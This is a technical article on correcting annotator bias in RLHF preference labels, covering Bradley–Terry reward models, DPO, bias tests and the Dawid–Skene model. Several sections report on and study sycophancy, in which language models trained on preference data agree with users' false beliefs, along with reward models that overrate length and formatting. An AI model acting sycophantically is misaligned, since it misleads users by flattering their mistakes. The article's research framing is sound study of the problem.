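# Correcting annotator bias in human preference labels for reward models, and the assumption of a single true label

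## Preference labels, reward models and the idea of a true label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of labels, fit a reward model that predicts them, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as explaining an idea clearly or giving tactful advice.

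Annotators make both random and systematic errors. An annotator who clicks carelessly will err in both directions about equally often, but one who mistakes length for thoroughness will consistently favour long answers. If most annotators do this, the trained model will come to favour long answers too. Researchers have proposed a range of methods for estimating and removing such systematic errors. Each method relies on some idea of the label the annotator should have given, usually called the true label or the ground truth. This idea has at least four meanings, which can conflict.

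### Collecting the labels

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how preference labels are collected. An annotator converses with a model, sees two candidate replies, and picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale, which the AI company Anthropic used in its early work, has no midpoint, so annotators must choose a side. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only which reply won. Other datasets start with separate ratings of each answer, and their makers pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

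Most developers buy human labels from outside vendors. They agree on long written instructions with the vendor, which delivers the labels in weekly batches. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. The cost helps explain why AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people, now supply the labels in most popular public preference datasets. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels goes into the leading commercial models.

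A preference label compares two answers to the same prompt. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the other, not correct in any absolute sense, and both may be wrong.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. To connect scores with labels, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

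P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between the two scores equals the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. A wins 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 57% when it is 0.3, and 73% when it is 1.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label the training program computes a loss and adjusts the model to lower it:

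loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.3 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.55. If it scores the rejected answer 0.3 higher, the loss is 0.85. When many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p. The fitted scores therefore reproduce the vote share regardless of what produced it, because the loss does not distinguish votes for quality from votes for length.

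The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Even unlimited labels therefore could not determine the overall level of the scores, and statisticians call this level "not identifiable".

The formula also assumes something about how people choose, and that assumption can be false. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In one illustrative clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In another, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, which would be the first one, because the crash happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people judge how far the behaviour falls short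 of the best available, and this model predicted real annotators' choices better than the sum of rewards did. A developer who assumes the wrong model of how people choose can therefore recover the wrong reward even when annotators make no mistakes.

### From scores to a trained model

In this setting the language model under training goes by the name of the policy, and a frozen copy from before preference training serves as the reference policy. The training program draws prompts, lets the policy answer them, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. It aims to maximise

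average score − β × (distance between the policy and the reference policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimizing a policy too hard against it produces badly written answers that still get high scores.

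This problem has an exact solution. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability. Then

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent deserves attention. If A scores 0.3 above B and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving A over B by e³, or about 20. Modest gaps in score turn into large changes in behaviour.

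Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z terms cancel, since both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

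With DPO, the developer can train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still gives slightly better models in most comparisons, but that DPO is much simpler to run, and developers use both. The choice hardly matters for bias, because DPO fits a reward model implicitly and makes the same assumption, stated in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), that each label is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap between two answers.

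### Noise and bias

Noise is random error that averages out as labels accumulate. Bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3 in log-odds. Unbiased annotators would pick the long answer 42.6% of the time. Now let 20% of the labels flip at random, because people misread or click the wrong button. The long answer keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the short answer's, which brings it to 45.5%, still less than half. The fitted gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, and a developer who wants to be reasonably sure of the ranking needs about 500 labels on the pair instead of 180. This kind of noise is expensive, but buying more labels solves the problem, because the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

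If no labels are flipped but annotators add 0.5 to the long answer's score for its length, the log-odds go from −0.3 to +0.2 and the long answer wins 55% of the time. The ranking is now reversed, and collecting more labels makes the wrong majority more likely. The long answer wins the majority about four times in five with 100 labels and almost always with 1,000. In real datasets each pair gets only a few labels, and the reward model combines information across pairs. This doesn't correct the bias, because length is easy to detect in any answer and a shared preference for it is one of the clearest patterns in the dataset to fit.

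Policy training then amplifies the difference. With β at 0.1, training on clean labels multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 20, and training on labels with random flips multiplies them by 6. Training on the length-biased labels multiplies the odds of the *long* answer by about 7.

Annotator errors do damage when they correlate with some property of the answer. Randomizing the order of the answers turns a bias toward one position into noise. Suppose annotators add the same 0.5 to whichever answer appears on the left, and the software assigns positions at random. The long answer wins 55% of the time on the left and 31% on the right, or 43% overall, which is almost exactly the rate unbiased annotators would give. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also uses random ordering, to prove that label flips that are more common in one position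 have the same effect as flips that are equally common in both. The paper then gives a guarantee for a family of loss functions, called symmetric, that holds at any flip rate below one half.

Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels fit this picture fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, close to the result with clean labels. With every label random, it scored 0.532, barely above chance. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), reward models were trained on Anthropic's public comparisons with a growing share of the labels swapped. For DeBERTa, a small older model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped. For Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 33%. The arithmetic above predicts halving at 25%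 when gaps are small.

Swapping 50% of the labels removes all the information in them, but the scores in the paper did not become random. Their correlation with answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Heavy noise seems to make a reward model rely on surface features, so the distinction between noise and bias is less clear in a trained network than in theory.

The same cause can also produce either random noise or consistent bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) discuss how an annotator's mood or fatigue affects judgments. If these states vary independently and centre on a stable preference, they add noise. But if working conditions keep most annotators strained for months, and strain makes people reward soothing answers, averaging won't remove the resulting shift, even if the annotators never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk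 offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it, though researchers have documented other consistent errors in real labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Four meanings of "true label"

The worked example assumed that the short answer was better by 0.3, but with real labels the true difference is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the usual substitute as a fixed probability that one answer would beat the other under an idealised preference process. That probability depends on which process is treated as ideal. Researchers have at least four candidates for the target, which is what a corrected label is supposed to represent.

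Suppose that a user asks when people first reached the South Pole. The short answer gives the date, 14 December 1911, and names Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party. The long answer gives the same date and adds four paragraphs about the race with Robert Scott, but it wrongly lists four men in Scott's polar party instead of five. An annotator, a history teacher near the end of a long shift, picks the short answer. Suppose also that 60% of the product's users would pick the long one and very few would notice the error. Their preference for length adds 0.4 to the log-odds of picking the long answer.

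| What the true label means | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about which answer is correct | The short answer wins | Only the long answer contains a false statement |
| The share of a named population that prefers an answer | 60% for the long answer | This is how the product's users would vote |
| What this annotator would say on reflection | The long answer wins | Rested, she would forgive the slip for the sake of the story |
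| Quality once length is set aside | A tie | Length accounts for the whole of the 60–40 split |

The teacher's recorded label is right if labels should track correctness, but a mistake if they should reflect her own considered view. If they should represent the population, her label is one legitimate expression of the view held by the 40%. If length is ignored, the opposite label would be just as good.

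*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines what annotators' judgments are supposed to represent and shows how much of the practical work depends on the answer. If labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is right, then developers should hire people who know the subject and treat disagreement as error. Majority voting also makes sense in this case, because when voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, a large majority is almost certainly right. But most of what developers want from preference labels is not a matter of fact in this way. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where an annotator can't look up which one is correct.

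The true value can instead be the share of a population that prefers an answer. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from this idea and defines a "ground-truth human preference distribution" over a population of evaluators. If 60% of the population prefers the long answer, then 60% is the true value, and rounding it to "the long answer wins" loses information. Agreement between annotators is no longer a sign of quality, because a divided population should produce divided labels. Quality depends instead on whether the annotators resemble the population, so somebody has to specify which population that is.

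Published projects have named very different target populations, or none. Coyne quotes the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe much later work followed: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold. In effect, the target population was the research team, and the annotators stood in for it. That same year, Anthropic's team "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement.

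Coyne also raises the possibility that a representative group of annotators might have the authority to decide how a system behaves, as a small legislature would. Their labels would then be votes that set the standard rather than measurements of it, and a statistician who "corrected" them would be changing the group's decision.

The annotator's view on reflection is closer to what psychologists mean by a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say standard practice assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the signal when people disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort them. A developer can look for signs of a genuine preference.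 It should stay the same when the question is asked again weeks later or in different words, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what they actually choose. One test of the teacher's label would be to show her the same pair on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every annotator has a settled view, and other critics object to combining the preferences of people who want different things into a single target.

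Setting an attribute aside gives the most engineered target of the four. The developer decides that a property should not count, such as length, heavy formatting, or a name that signals the writer's gender, and tries to estimate how annotators would have chosen without its influence. This counterfactual label is separate from the correct one. Estimating it does not account for the slip about Scott's party, because annotators who overlook an error leave no trace of it in their labels.

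Preference labels alone cannot establish what counts as bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in their model, the votes look identical whether long answers really are better or every annotator overrates length by the same amount. They call the choice between those readings a normative decision. For example, a reader who wanted the story of a race would say that the extra paragraphs made a longer answer better.

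Every correction method has to adopt one of these targets, because correcting a label means moving it toward some value. In the South Pole example, a method that looks for a correct answer behind the disagreement may well rate the 40% as poor annotators and reduce their weight, even though the facts support their choice. A method that subtracts the effect of length will produce a tie, and one that estimates the population's view should leave the 60/40 split unchanged.

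The labels may not all measure the same thing. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of those words to apply. One annotator could reasonably have applied the company's idea, another the public's and a third her own, and a dataset of wins and losses would not show which idea each had used.

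## Testing preference labels for systematic error

The cheapest way to start testing preference labels for a suspected bias is to examine the labels already collected. Later tests need new labels, then new answers, and finally some control over how the annotators work.

### Comparing win rates

One way to test for systematic error is to count how often an answer with some attribute, such as a bulleted list, wins against an answer without it. If neither the attribute nor anything that goes with it affects annotators' choices, the win rate should be close to 50%.

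Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the formatting and length of winning and losing answers in 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. If lists appeared independently in the two answers of a pair, the answer with a list won about 58% of the pairs in which only one had a list. The same calculation gives 63% for bold text.

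These counts can mislead because attributes are correlated. More than 70 models supplied the answers, and a strong model may write more lists and also give better advice. Lists would then win often even if no voter cared about them. Regression partly corrects for this by estimating the effect of each attribute while holding the others fixed.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They were looking for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which came closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted

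P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are level, and α is the weight of that feature. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always at the top, and truthfulness also won votes. Together the 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

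This is decent evidence that agreeing with the user makes an answer more likely to be chosen, but the regression adjusts only for features that someone listed and GPT-4 judged. If agreeable answers were also better in some unlisted way, the weight on agreement would include the effect of that difference. The method also has too little data to estimate an attribute's effect when both answers in most pairs share it.

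### Swapping the order

Position on the screen is the easiest attribute to isolate, because software can swap two answers without changing their text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With roughly 9,000 tasks, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may favour the answer they read last. Separate helpfulness ratings showed a similar gap, but annotators gave them with both answers in view, so the same order effect could have influenced them. Separating the two explanations would require showing the same pairs in reverse order.

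A swap test shows an annotator the same two answers in both orders, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose the answers are equally good and she judges each showing independently. With no order bias, she picks the same answer twice in 50% of pairs, the left slot twice in 25% and the right slot twice in 25%. If order bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is on the left, she still picks the same answer twice in 47% of pairs, but she picks the left slot twice in 39% and the right slot twice in only 14%. The bias is visible in the gap between the two slots, because the share of pairs where her verdict reverses rises only from 50% to 53%.

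In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges were shown each pair in both orders. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. Humans seem steadier. *PARIKSHA* (2024), another multilingual study, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the options flipped, and human verdicts matched more than 90% of the time on average, as did the AI judge's. Surprisingly, the four AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts on pairs of summaries. Part of the difference may be that some studies used more closely matched pairs, on which verdicts reverse more often even without any bias.

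A project that randomises the order can also estimate the order effect without repeating a single pair. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry model, so that apart from ties

log-odds(A beats B) = r(A) − r(B) + δ

where A is the answer in the first slot and δ is the advantage of being there.

An order effect is one of the less worrying biases a developer can find, because randomizing the order of the answers turns it into noise. Swapping the order doesn't reveal a preference for long or confident answers, because an answer keeps those qualities in either position.

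### Editing one attribute

An experimenter can test whether an attribute itself makes annotators prefer an answer by changing only that attribute and collecting new labels. Developers also use these pairs of original and edited answers to retrain reward models, but the pairs are informative even without retraining.

Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at four different points in the same answer, with and without a "Sponsored" label. Human annotators compared every pair of positions on six questions, giving 18,576 judgments. Overall, annotators tended to prefer answers where the advertisement was harder to notice, and adding the label shifted their preferred position toward the end of the answer. Nothing else differed apart from small changes in wording to fit each position, so the position and the label must have caused these effects.

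An attribute's effect on votes is not necessarily an error. Readers may have good reason to dislike an advertisement that interrupts an answer. An edit can establish that an attribute changes votes, but not whether it should. Ferrara and colleagues raised this normative question about length.

Factual errors make a better test case, because tone doesn't affect whether a statement is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They paid crowdworkers 60 pence a pair to mark errors, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked a subset of the answers themselves as an expert check. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong.

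| Tone | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The experts found errors twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones. The crowdworkers found errors at 57% of the experts' rate in cautious answers and 9% of it in authoritative ones.

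The expert column is essential because the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experts also ran the study, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They marked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so each expert figure is based on about 60 answers. This makes the exact rates uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2% versus 25%.

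Sharma and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers prefer answers that agree with a false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, showed five crowdworkers a persuasive answer that endorsed it and another that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who held the false beliefs. The researchers had also picked each endorsing answer from 4,096 candidates for its high score, so the result doesn't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for good writing.

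An edit test finds only the biases people thought to look for. Zhang and colleagues removed single formatting patterns from answers and scored both versions with reward models. FsfairX scored the version with a list higher in 68.5% of pairs. A successor retrained to remove several other biases did so in 84%.

### Changing the annotation conditions

Some biases come from how annotation work is organised. Researchers can test for these by keeping the answers fixed and varying the instructions, the workload or the annotators, since editing the answers will not reveal them.

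Hosking and colleagues did a small version of this. One group of annotators checked each answer against a list of error types before giving it an overall score, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's scores tracked the errors more closely in almost every category, so the checklist had changed what annotators counted toward quality. The comparison doesn't show which group was right. A developer who cares most about accuracy would want the first group's scores, while one who wants to know how users react unprompted would want the second's.

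In many projects, the annotator who converses with the model also labels its replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, because people who hold a misconception will write it into the prompt and then reward the reply that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but one could do so by comparing the labels that prompt writers and other annotators give to the same pairs of replies.

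Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express their hypothesis about working conditions as a model in which the dataset records an average over the annotators' changing states. In the simplest version, a fraction f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain changes the chance of picking a certain kind of answer by d. If p₀ is the share of votes that answer would get without strain, then

recorded share = p₀ + f × d

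Suppose that 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and that strain makes an annotator 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the soothing answer. The gap in fitted scores shifts by 0.12 in the same direction, and with β at 0.1, policy training multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by about 3.3.

Annotators who work for the same vendor may do worse in the same months, in which case 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent annotators. The effective number is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where N is the number of annotators, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. This correlation doesn't change the average shift but makes it much harder to measure.

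These figures are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit plan but did not measure an effect. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and they found little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. They predict that annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires work histories that companies keep private.

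For outsiders, who can examine only the finished models, the plan proposes 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others plainly factual, and measures such as how early an answer offers emotional validation. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of one open model. It would show whether the measures are reliable, but not whether annotators' strain caused any difference.

### Why agreement is not enough

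Teams often judge the quality of their labels by how much annotators agree. Low agreement can be a sign of careless workers or vague instructions, but high agreement is weak evidence against a bias that all the annotators share, since such a bias can raise agreement. Two annotators who see no difference between two answers will agree half the time. If both lean toward the longer answer by 2 in log-odds, each picks it 88% of the time and they agree 79% of the time.

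Errors that everyone overlooks have a similar effect. Suppose a quarter of answers contain a factual error, but each annotator flags only 2% of answers, at random. Any two annotators will agree on about 96% of answers, nearly always because neither flagged an error. Statistics that correct for chance agreement don't correct for shared mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, before they varied the tone, chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they describe as good. Their later comparison with experts suggests that crowdworkers of this kind miss most of the errors.

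Developers can also raise agreement by discarding labels. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489 on a similar scale. They kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped the tasks where even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping tasks with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering may well remove noise, but if all the annotators overrate confident answers, the filters will keep the affected pairs.

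Repeating the measurement doesn't expose systematic error either. Ai and colleagues split their conversations into random halves, estimated the preferred advertisement positions in each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97. More conversations labeled by similar annotators would therefore give much the same result, including any bias those annotators share. Similarly, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if a reward model's training and held-out labels come from the same workforce, a model that has learned the workforce's bias will score higher for it.

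### How training amplifies a bias

A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed examples containing bold text or lists from a large set of AI-labelled preferences. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. Without these pairs, the reward model favoured the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised this to 77.5%, and adding the same proportion of bold pairs raised the figure for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

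The filtering limits how far this result carries over to ordinary datasets. The added pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about lists, and the answer with a list won in every pair. In most real data, some answers with lists lose, and those losses would offset part of the effect.

Policies trained against these reward models with DPO used more bold text and more lists than before. Even the policy trained against the filtered reward model did this, so deleting the suspect examples had not been enough. An iterative form of DPO, which keeps generating and scoring new answers, reached about the same level of bias after 20,000 training examples as ordinary DPO did after 60,000.

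Training does not amplify every bias, however, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when it will. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the policy's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Since training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers

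with both averages weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. When β is large, training is gentle and the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. When β is small, a few very high scores can decide the matter.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user half the time. Every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the rest are especially charming and score 3. The average score for agreement is only 0.3, so gentle training with β at 2 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 45%. Harder training with β at 0.5 and the same scores raises it from 50% to 85%. If the reference policy almost always corrected the user, neither setting would change the rate much, because training would have few agreeing answers to promote.

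For gentle training, the condition can be traced back to how annotators vote between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the gap in average scores is positive exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement is positive. The sign of that average can differ from the majority verdict. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine of ten pairs and 5% in the tenth. Annotators favour agreement in most pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.11, so gentle training makes the policy less sycophantic.

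To measure how often reward models score sycophantic agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of N sampled answers produced more agreement as N grew, and on the others it produced less. The scores alone do not show whether annotators had rewarded agreement or the reward models had failed to identify the right answer.

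The condition also implies a remedy, which is to lower the score of every agreeing answer by β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. In the example with β at 0.5, this penalty is 0.86 and returns agreement to 50%. Applying it requires software that reliably detects agreement with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues have not tried this version in training.

The outcome depends on the prompts, the starting policy and the strength of training, so mixed results are to be expected. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had already found that an earlier Claude model was less likely to repeat users' mistakes when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick its best-scoring answers. But repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning.

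Preference labels are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 open models saved at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with further training. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so even perfectly corrected preference labels would not have removed all of its sycophancy.

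## Estimating annotators' error rates together with the true label

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. A developer who knew each annotator's error rate could weight the votes accordingly, but measuring error rates seems to require the correct labels, which nobody has. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the error rates and the correct labels from the votes alone. In their data, five anaesthetists had read forms on 45 patients and used a four-point scale to grade each patient's health before an operation (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The same model is now used for preference labels.

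### The Dawid–Skene model

In the simplest version, every pair of answers has a hidden true label, A or B, which names the better answer. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each vote for each true label. This is the matrix of an imaginary annotator who leans toward whichever answer occupies slot A:

| | She votes A | She votes B |
|---|---|---|
| True label is A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
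| True label is B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Her vote for A multiplies the odds that A is the true label by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while her vote for B multiplies the odds of B by 0.60/0.05, or 12. Her votes for B are stronger evidence because she leans toward slot A, and weighting her votes this way corrects for that bias.

A bias toward length doesn't show up in the matrix the way harsh grading does. In the anaesthetists' data, a grade meant the same thing for every patient, so a doctor who graded too harshly would have a lopsided matrix. In preference data, A and B only mark the position of each answer. If long answers appear equally often in both positions, an annotator who favours length has the same error rate in both rows and looks inaccurate rather than biased.

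The model gives the votes on one pair the probability

P(votes) = π(A) × ∏ C_j(A, v_j) + π(B) × ∏ C_j(B, v_j)

where π(A) is the share of pairs whose true label is A, v_j is annotator j's vote, and C_j(A, v_j) is the entry in her matrix for that vote when the true label is A. Each product runs over the annotators who labelled the pair. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives the likelihood, and fitting the model means choosing the shares and matrices that make it as large as possible.

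Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is better. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be the better answer. The annotators vote A, B and B.

- If A is the true label, the votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If B is the true label, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability that A is correct is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, even though the majority voted against it. In log-odds, the first annotator's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the other votes has a weight of 0.41, so six of the less accurate annotators would have to disagree with her to outvote her.

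### Finding the accuracies

Annotators' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree with each other. In this example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. If all three are better than chance, only accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 produce these rates.

Dawid and Skene found the estimates with expectation–maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between two updates. The expectation step takes the current matrices as correct and computes the probability of each true label for every pair, as in the calculation above. The maximization step takes those probabilities as correct and recounts each annotator's votes. For example, the new entry for voting B when the true label is A is

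C_j(A, B) = (sum of P(true label is A) over the pairs where j voted B) / (sum of P(true label is A) over all pairs j labelled)

The new π(A) is the average of P(true label is A) over all pairs. The procedure then repeats from the expectation step until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the three annotators label 1,000 pairs and their votes fall in exactly the expected proportions. All three agree on 340 pairs, the first disagrees with the other two on 180, and each of the others is the lone dissenter on 240. For simplicity, assume each annotator has a single accuracy and the prior odds stay even. EM usually starts from the majority vote. The first annotator sided with the majority 820 times and the others 760 times each, so the first accuracy estimates are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. With these estimates, a vote of A, B, B gives A a probability of 0.31. One round of EM changes the estimates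 to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.70 and raises the probability of A to 0.41. Several hundred more rounds bring the accuracies close to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and the probability close to 0.80. Dawid and Skene called EM "a slow but sure way" of reaching the maximum.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum. Pullin and colleagues note that with small datasets, EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 1 would overrule any number of colleagues. Prior distributions on the matrices prevent this.

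When its assumptions hold, the Dawid–Skene model clearly beats majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated votes, with three, five or seven per item. Its labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than the majority's, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate when the simulation left out adversarial annotators. A simpler rule with one weight per annotator barely improved on the majority, and with three votes per item it gave identical results. However, the simulation drew every vote independently, and real annotators' errors may be correlated.

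### What the votes cannot reveal

The model assumes that each pair has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent once that label is fixed. Annotators must also be better than chance on the whole, because the votes alone can't distinguish accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 from accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 with every true label reversed. The two solutions have the same likelihood. Starting EM from the majority vote normally leads to the one in which most annotators are right more than half the time.

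Two annotators have only one agreement rate between them, and many combinations of accuracies can explain it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted the model to two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

Systematic error breaks the independence assumption. Imagine four annotators and thousands of pairs, with the longer answer better in half of them. Three annotators choose the longer answer 90% of the time regardless of quality. The fourth ignores length and chooses the better answer 90% of the time. The first three agree with one another on 82% of pairs, and the fourth agrees with each of them on 50%. The best-fitting solution gets all four accuracies wrong:

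| Annotators | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three who favour length | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One who judges quality | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The hidden label in this solution is "the longer answer". Given that label, the four votes are independent, so the model fits perfectly and no test of fit would detect the mistake. The fourth annotator's estimated accuracy is 0.5, which gives their vote no weight, whereas majority voting would at least count it.

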